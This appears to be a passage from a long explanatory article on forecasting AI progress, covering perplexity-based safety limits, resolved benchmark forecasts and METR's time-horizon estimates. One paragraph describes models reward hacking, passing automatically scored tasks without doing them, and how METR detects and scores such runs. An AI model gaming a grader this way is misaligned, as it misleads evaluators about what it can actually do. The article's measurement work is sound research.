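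Pachocki filled in the last column after the fact. He writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, replied more bluntly that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. The series therefore supports expecting models with a lower loss to be able to do more, but it doesn't show at what loss any particular ability will appear.

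In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the loss barely changed in the middle of the series, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This makes the loss an awkward measure of progress. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of perplexity as a measure, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

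The loss then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. Someone extending the series in late 2025 would have expected almost no improvement. This is consistent with the success of the GPT-4 forecast, which was for a known amount of compute and a fixed method. The new series plots loss over time, and its slope depends on when the company finds better methods and decides to train larger models.

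Part of the curve's shape may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a text of 1,000 tokens average 0.80, for a total of 800. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 longer tokens and the total stays at 800, the average rises to 0.89 even though the model predicts the text just as well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is but does not rule it out.

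No one knows how low the loss can go, either. Pachocki writes that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The floor also matters for forecasting the loss. With the exponent from the earlier example, −0.15, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 8 times the compute if the floor is 0.50, but about 850 times if it is 0.65. A developer can estimate the floor from its own small runs, but outsiders with a handful of published values can do little to tell these cases apart.

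A small change in the average loss can also correspond to a large change on the few tokens that matter most. Suppose one token in a hundred determines whether a program works, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 5% to 37%. The loss on that token falls from 3 to 1, but the average falls by only 0.02. Slightly better guesses about routine parts of the code could lower the average by the same amount and make little difference to whether the program works.

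Pachocki bases his boldest forecast on an analogy with mathematics, not on extending the curve. He thinks something similar to the sudden run of mathematical results could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, though he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

He also proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI systems better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date. Companies can compare their models' losses, but doing so takes some coordination. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI head, suggested that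 companies with different tokenizers could report the loss per byte of text instead.

Developers can estimate a large model's loss, unlike most benchmark scores, from small runs before training it, so they could know in advance whether it would cross an agreed line. But a company could stay on the permitted side of that line and still make its models more capable through post-training. OpenAI improved its models this way for almost three years while its loss hardly moved.

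## Forecasts of benchmark scores and how they turned out

Forecasters outside the AI companies mostly predict benchmark scores, which companies publish with almost every new model. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, but since 2021 several groups have published predictions for specific dates, many of which have now passed.

### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

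In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters could use any method, including trend extrapolation, base rates and expert opinion.

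The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and more than 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high. But the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. The MMLU score was about 68%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters' errors were smaller on the other two benchmarks. Progress was slower than forecast on one of these, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

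The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The contest platform also limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

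Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports did well. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. He had looked at the overall trend but also listed specific improvements he expected, such as larger models, and most of them happened. Extrapolating the previous year's gain of 43 percentage points on MATH would have been much less accurate, giving a forecast of 94%.

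A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems later reached on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Participants did not underestimate technological progress in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

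### A formula and a crowd

A more formal method appears in Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Earlier work, including Owen's in 2024, had predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute. Pimpale and colleagues compared that approach with forecasts made in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. This line gives the rating to expect at a future date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores:

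score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b))), with a and b estimated from existing models

In hindcasts on 38 models and six benchmarks, the two-step forecasts had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for fitting scores directly to release dates and 11.9 for fitting them to compute. A version that replaced the ratings with a summary of each model's scores on several benchmarks had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but those scores are not always available for the leading models. All these figures are based on only a few leading models.

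Pimpale and colleagues used the ratings to forecast scores for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple software setup and in the best published setups. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple setup and 62.2% in the best published one.

At about the same time, 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the outcomes. The formula's figures for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best setups, because the outcomes are record scores.

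| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Formula | Median of 421 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2.0% | none | 40% | 40.7% |

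On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches a strong human solution. The formula's forecast there was far too low, but it was based only on simple setups, and the outcome comes from five of the seven tasks. On the two benchmarks where the comparison is fair, the crowd and the formula made nearly the same forecasts. The formula was 6 points too high on one and 16 too low on the other, which is consistent with the errors in its hindcasts.

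The crowd's result on FrontierMath looks better than it was because some people made their forecasts after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered her predictions about a week before the o3 result. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

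People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

### Floors and ceilings

Extending a trend in a straight line gives misleading forecasts when the score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical question grow by a factor of about 4.5 every six months. The last column shows the forecast you get by assuming that each gain will equal the one before.

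| Month | Score | Forecast made six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 6 | 5% | |
| 12 | 18% | 8% |
| 18 | 50% | 32% |
| 24 | 82% | 82% |
| 30 | 95% | 114% |
| 36 | 99% | 109% |

The model improves steadily, but the forecasts are too low at first and too high later. The results for 2025 roughly fit this pattern. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% or more. Three benchmarks are not much evidence, though, and most of these forecasters did not simply extrapolate in a straight line.

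Scores on new benchmarks usually start near the minimum because designers choose problems that current models fail, so at first there is hardly any trend to extrapolate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper on combining test results, notes that a single benchmark covers such a narrow range of difficulty that it may not show even major differences between models. Once models reach that range, scores can rise very quickly.

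The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate at launch in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5%. The foundation reported a best score of 30% in July and 62.7% in September.

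The September figure also depends on the software around the model. To compare companies, ARC Prize uses the 62.7% from its standard setup. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. A forecast of "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" could be off by 37 points depending on which setup counts.

Small benchmarks make the problem worse. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

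The test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so it gives little evidence of how much better GPT-5.2 was, even though the result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, while the four best earlier models solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The 95% confidence interval around GPT-5.2's score of 33% runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was a forecast of the highest score.

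### Faulty questions

Fitting an S-shaped curve avoids forecasts above 100%, but the forecaster has to know where the curve levels off. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a limit of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. If some questions are faulty, the real limit is lower.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed these 82 but solved every other problem would score about 84%.

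This could explain why forecasts of 87% and 88% were too high. Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that explanation because other analyses had found errors in only 5 to 10% of problems, and because models had between them solved 87% of the problems Epoch tested. Faulty tests don't set a hard limit on scores, since a model can sometimes pass one. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise scores. The score alone doesn't show how much faulty tests lowered it or leaked answers raised it.

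In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The crowd's nearly perfect forecast for the end of 2025 was therefore for scores on the uncorrected version. The rise in Tier 4 scores from 5% to 97.6% is also measured across two different sets of problems.

Connecting an old benchmark to its replacement is also hard. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Differences between models on the new test were about 1.3 times as large in percentage points, twice as large on a logarithmic scale, and about the same in log-odds. The new test also contains different kinds of questions, so no conversion is clearly correct. A forecaster who joins the two series has to pick a conversion, and the choice changes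 the slope of the combined trend.

### Two forecasts of the time horizon

METR's time horizon is not capped at 100%, so forecasters can extend it as an exponential. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. The time horizon did not grow that fast, but it did grow faster than its long-run trend. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time that year at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

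He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised it to just under 30% for nearly the same deadline.

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record was then 154, and adding another year of progress at the recent rate of 15.5 points gives almost exactly her forecast.

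Within weeks, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Going from 4.8 to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and this one model apparently accounted for 1.3 of them. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double about every three months.

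The measurement is weak evidence for such a large change. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value were at the lower end, the new model would have barely improved on the old one, and if it were at the upper end, the model would already have passed Cotra's 80th percentile. METR had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

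Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally and relies partly on other evidence, such as AI agents having built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. She also thinks her colleagues may struggle to create tasks hard enough to keep measuring time horizons through the end of the year, so there may be no reliable measurement to compare her forecast with when it can be checked on 31 December 2026.

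### Do forecasters usually underestimate AI?

On language-model benchmarks, the large errors of 2021 and 2022 were nearly all underestimates. Forecasts for the end of 2025 erred in both directions. The crowd's forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and about right on two, while Cotra's were too high on most. This is evidence that forecasters, especially generalists, used to underestimate progress, but it doesn't justify adding a fixed correction to every new forecast. The errors are also not independent, because a single advance such as o3 can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

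It is also unclear whether trend extrapolation is more accurate than judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and even their combined median did not clearly beat it. But this result covers all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes it partly to the many quantities that changed slowly. On AI benchmarks, the formula and the crowd roughly tied in 2025, and Steinhardt's list of expected improvements was much more accurate in 2023 than assuming the previous year's gain would repeat. Judgement seems most useful just after a jump in scores, when the latest rate of improvement is least likely to continue.

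People also remember some forecasts much better than others. In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and its experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

Yudkowsky gave the event about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question. If someone makes a hundred well-calibrated forecasts of 8%, about eight of the events will happen, and anyone who hears only about those eight will think the forecaster is far too cautious.

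Overoptimistic forecasts are easy to find. Elon Musk predicted that in 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, but none did.

Because of timing, the forecasts already known to be wrong will also include too many underestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before its deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast of 14% for 2026 was exceeded almost immediately. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and nobody can say yet whether they were too high.

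Cotra also named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five harder ones that it probably would not. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written in August, she estimates that AI is reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. She had given an 80% chance to AI organising a child's birthday party by the end of the year, but with four and a half months left she had found no clear example.

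## METR's time horizon: how the number is made and how fast it grows

The time horizon is expressed in hours of skilled human work, so unlike most benchmark scores, it means something to people who have never seen the test. METR published the first estimates in March 2025, and a year later the *New York Times* compared their growth to Moore's law. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity, and that a better method could change it. How far to trust the growth rate therefore depends on how METR produces the estimates.

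### The tasks and the people who timed them

From January to November 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The 66 tasks that take people the least time come from a set named SWAA. METR needed them to measure the oldest models, since GPT-2, from 2019, can do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

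A computer program decides whether each attempt passes or fails, so the instructions have to be precise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2025) describes one of the long tasks, which is to write software that processes payments in several currencies and time zones without counting any payment twice. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and experts took almost 24 hours on average. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, as it explains on the page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

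To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals to do them as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

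The contractors know nothing about a project before they start. Someone already familiar with it would probably be faster, so METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer.

METR then runs each AI model on each task, usually six to eight times. The AI's speed doesn't affect its time horizon. The AI is typically several times faster than a person, so a time horizon of 5 hours doesn't mean that it can work alone for 5 hours.

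### From passes and failures to a number of hours

METR assumes that an AI's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Alexander Barry of METR sets out the model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For a task that takes a person time t, it amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each AI separately, METR uses logistic regression to find the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that sixteen variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated tasks.

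Solving the equation for the task length at which the success rate is p gives METR's formula for other time horizons:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 2/3. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4 and 1/β is 1.5. Since (1/4)^1.5 is 1/8, the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours. The same curve gives these horizons at other success rates:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
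| 20% | 96 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 98% | 2 minutes |

Real curves are about this shallow. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.58.

When the curve is shallow, a small difference in success rate produces a large difference in the estimated time horizon. In the example, doubling the time horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the success rate on 12-hour tasks only from 50% to 61%. If METR's sample of long tasks is a little too easy or too hard, the estimate can be off by a factor of two.

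METR measures this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It creates many data sets by drawing at random, with replacement, from the families of tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the attempts at each task. It fits a curve to each data set and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons. For Opus 4.5, that range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original paper, said in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

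The interval accounts for chance in METR's selection of tasks, which Barry considers the most important source of uncertainty. It doesn't account for errors in the human completion times or doubts about the shape of the curve.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the tasks used and the models included. In January 2026, it replaced its original suite of about 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but some changed quite a lot. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old suite, while *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 3 hours on the new one.

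The last column below shows when the time horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR treats as a working month, at each doubling time. Each projection starts from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings.

| Published | Tasks | Models in the trend | Doubling time | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | original suite | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | April 2028 |
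| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| November 2026 | longer tasks added | up to GPT-6 Astra | about 3.6 months | March 2027 |

METR published the three January figures together, and they differ mainly in the year the trend starts (the longest also uses old-suite values for the oldest models). The choice of starting year changes the doubling time by a factor of 2.2 and the date by more than a year, yet people often quote a doubling time without giving the starting year. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. METR's first paper gave seven months, and four is close to METR's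 later figure for models released since 2023.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

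A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as growth by a factor of ten each year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, had already calculated that rate from the January estimates, compared with about a factor of three each year before 2024. The post attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing power. By November, the reported doubling time showed no sign of a slowdown.

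The update also gives an early indication of how accurate Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 will be. A time horizon of a working week is near the top of the range she gave in January but well below her revised guess in March. The year still had six weeks left, though, and METR had changed the tasks after she made both forecasts.

### Measuring the strongest models

An AI's estimate is most reliable when the suite contains plenty of tasks the AI can do and plenty it can't. By early 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken its contractors 8 hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task over 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

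With so few long tasks, the choice of statistical method matters more. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized large values of β. Such penalties, known as regularization, are often used to avoid extreme fits, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models pass most tasks, so their curves cross 50% near the end of the suite, and a shallower curve crosses later. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The penalty had also made the time horizons of weak models slightly too short, so it had exaggerated the growth from weak models to strong ones.

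Barry then looked for other choices that could matter as much. In one test, Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than its actual performance, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks.

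Other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2, though the variation was generally smaller for other models. Barry also checked how well each kind of curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness (β) for every AI predicted them best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise.

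A handful of tasks can also change the estimate substantially. METR has published about 15% of the suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks, and without the published tasks Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. The model may have seen the answers in training, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems of the same type, which involve making something run faster or score higher. Barry thinks the drop just shows how noisy the estimates are.

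The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts by METR's contractors are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, METR will tend to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which makes the strongest models' time horizons too long.

To estimate how much too long the time horizons are, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extended that relationship back to the point of zero error. This suggests that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but the reduction could be anywhere between 0 and 60%. Barry acknowledges that this method is itself an extrapolation beyond the available data.

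METR must also decide how to handle cheating. Because a program scores the runs, a model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review those runs before METR changes any scores.

How METR scores cheating could matter a great deal for the strongest models. Suppose the AI in the earlier example solves half of the 12-hour tasks honestly and passes another 10% by cheating. If METR counts those passes as failures, the AI's time horizon is 12 hours. If METR counts them as successes and β stays the same, the time horizon is 22 hours. The choice would mostly affect the level of the trend if models cheated at a steady rate, but it also changes the growth rate if newer models cheat more often than older ones.

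### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Nathan Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that the people who timed them were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers.

METR listed many of the differences between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, no task involves working with other people or AI agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require care with limited resources. Its researchers also found that AI did worse on messier tasks. AI's time horizon on real work might be shorter but still grow at the same rate, though METR's fit doesn't guarantee this. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the growth rate is not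 the same.

Witkin's complaint about the people METR timed on its tasks covers both small sample size, which causes random errors, and bias, which causes errors in a consistent direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates both effects. Including the uncertainty in the human times makes the confidence intervals around time horizons only 14% wider, so the small sample adds little uncertainty. But if METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than the professionals they are meant to represent, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

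METR also leaves out the times of people who failed. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after 8 hours would have needed longer to succeed. Kwa defends the choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. AI wrote nearly all of the code for this reanalysis, which appeared on a forum without formal peer review. But ErnestScribbler has published the code, and the result agrees with Kwa about the direction of the bias.

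Marcus thinks the original paper was mostly careful but rested on a flawed premise. He objects, among other things, to measuring AI by the tasks it gets right half the time. Nobody would employ an accountant whose figures were right half the time, and Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the curve in the earlier example, raising the required success rate from 50% to 98% reduces the time horizon from 12 hours to 2 minutes.

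METR has practical reasons for using 50%. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, since if 2% were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. The choice of success rate may also have little effect on the growth rate. If β is the same for every AI, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double equally fast. METR says the two trends are very similar, although individual models can depart from them. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

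An AI with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83% of pairings of an AI with a task, compared with the 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent. Users could therefore rely on an AI with a 50% success rate for some kinds of task, if they can find out which ones.

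### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus also objects to using human time to measure difficulty. A task can take a person hours because it is hard or because it is tedious, and tedium does not make a task harder for a computer. If a task's length were barely related to its difficulty for AI, success rates would hardly fall as tasks got longer, and the time horizon would mean very little.

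On METR's own tasks, how long a task takes humans is a good predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian checked this using item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers use to infer the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from which models passed it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. As a result, an AI needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

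Human time predicts AI success less well outside METR's suite. OpenAI found that the price paid for freelance software jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not predict whether its models succeeded. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found human time a poor predictor for video tasks and for a wide range of office work. Time horizons also vary between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks.

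Lewis, in *General capability*, raises the possibility that the exponential growth reflects how human completion times rise with difficulty. Suppose tasks are ordered by difficulty, and each takes a person twice as long as the one before. If AI advances by one task every seven months, its time horizon doubles every seven months, even though it is advancing at a constant rate. If each task instead took a person one hour longer than the one before, the same AI progress would produce linear growth.

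Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an ability score, using human completion times only to help estimate task difficulty. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so when the time horizon grows exponentially, the ability score rises linearly. The apparent exponential growth in capability therefore depends on the decision to convert ability into hours. This doesn't prove that AI progress is really linear, because the ability score is also only one possible scale.

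Hours are still a sensible unit for someone who wants to know how much human work AI can take over, and Lewis's argument doesn't make the measured growth any less real. The argument matters more for extending the trend, because a forecast for month-long tasks assumes that difficulty for AI keeps rising with human time at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why this should hold beyond the 30 hours covered by Time Horizon 1.1. If difficulty hardly rises between a week and a month, as it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, the time horizon will rise quickly with little improvement in AI, but if difficulty rises steeply there, the time horizon could stall while AI keeps improving.

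### Which errors cancel out in the growth rate

Kwa replies to many of the criticisms that the slope of the trend matters more than the value for any single model. The reason is clear from the formula for the doubling time between two models:

doubling time = months between them / log2(later horizon / earlier horizon)

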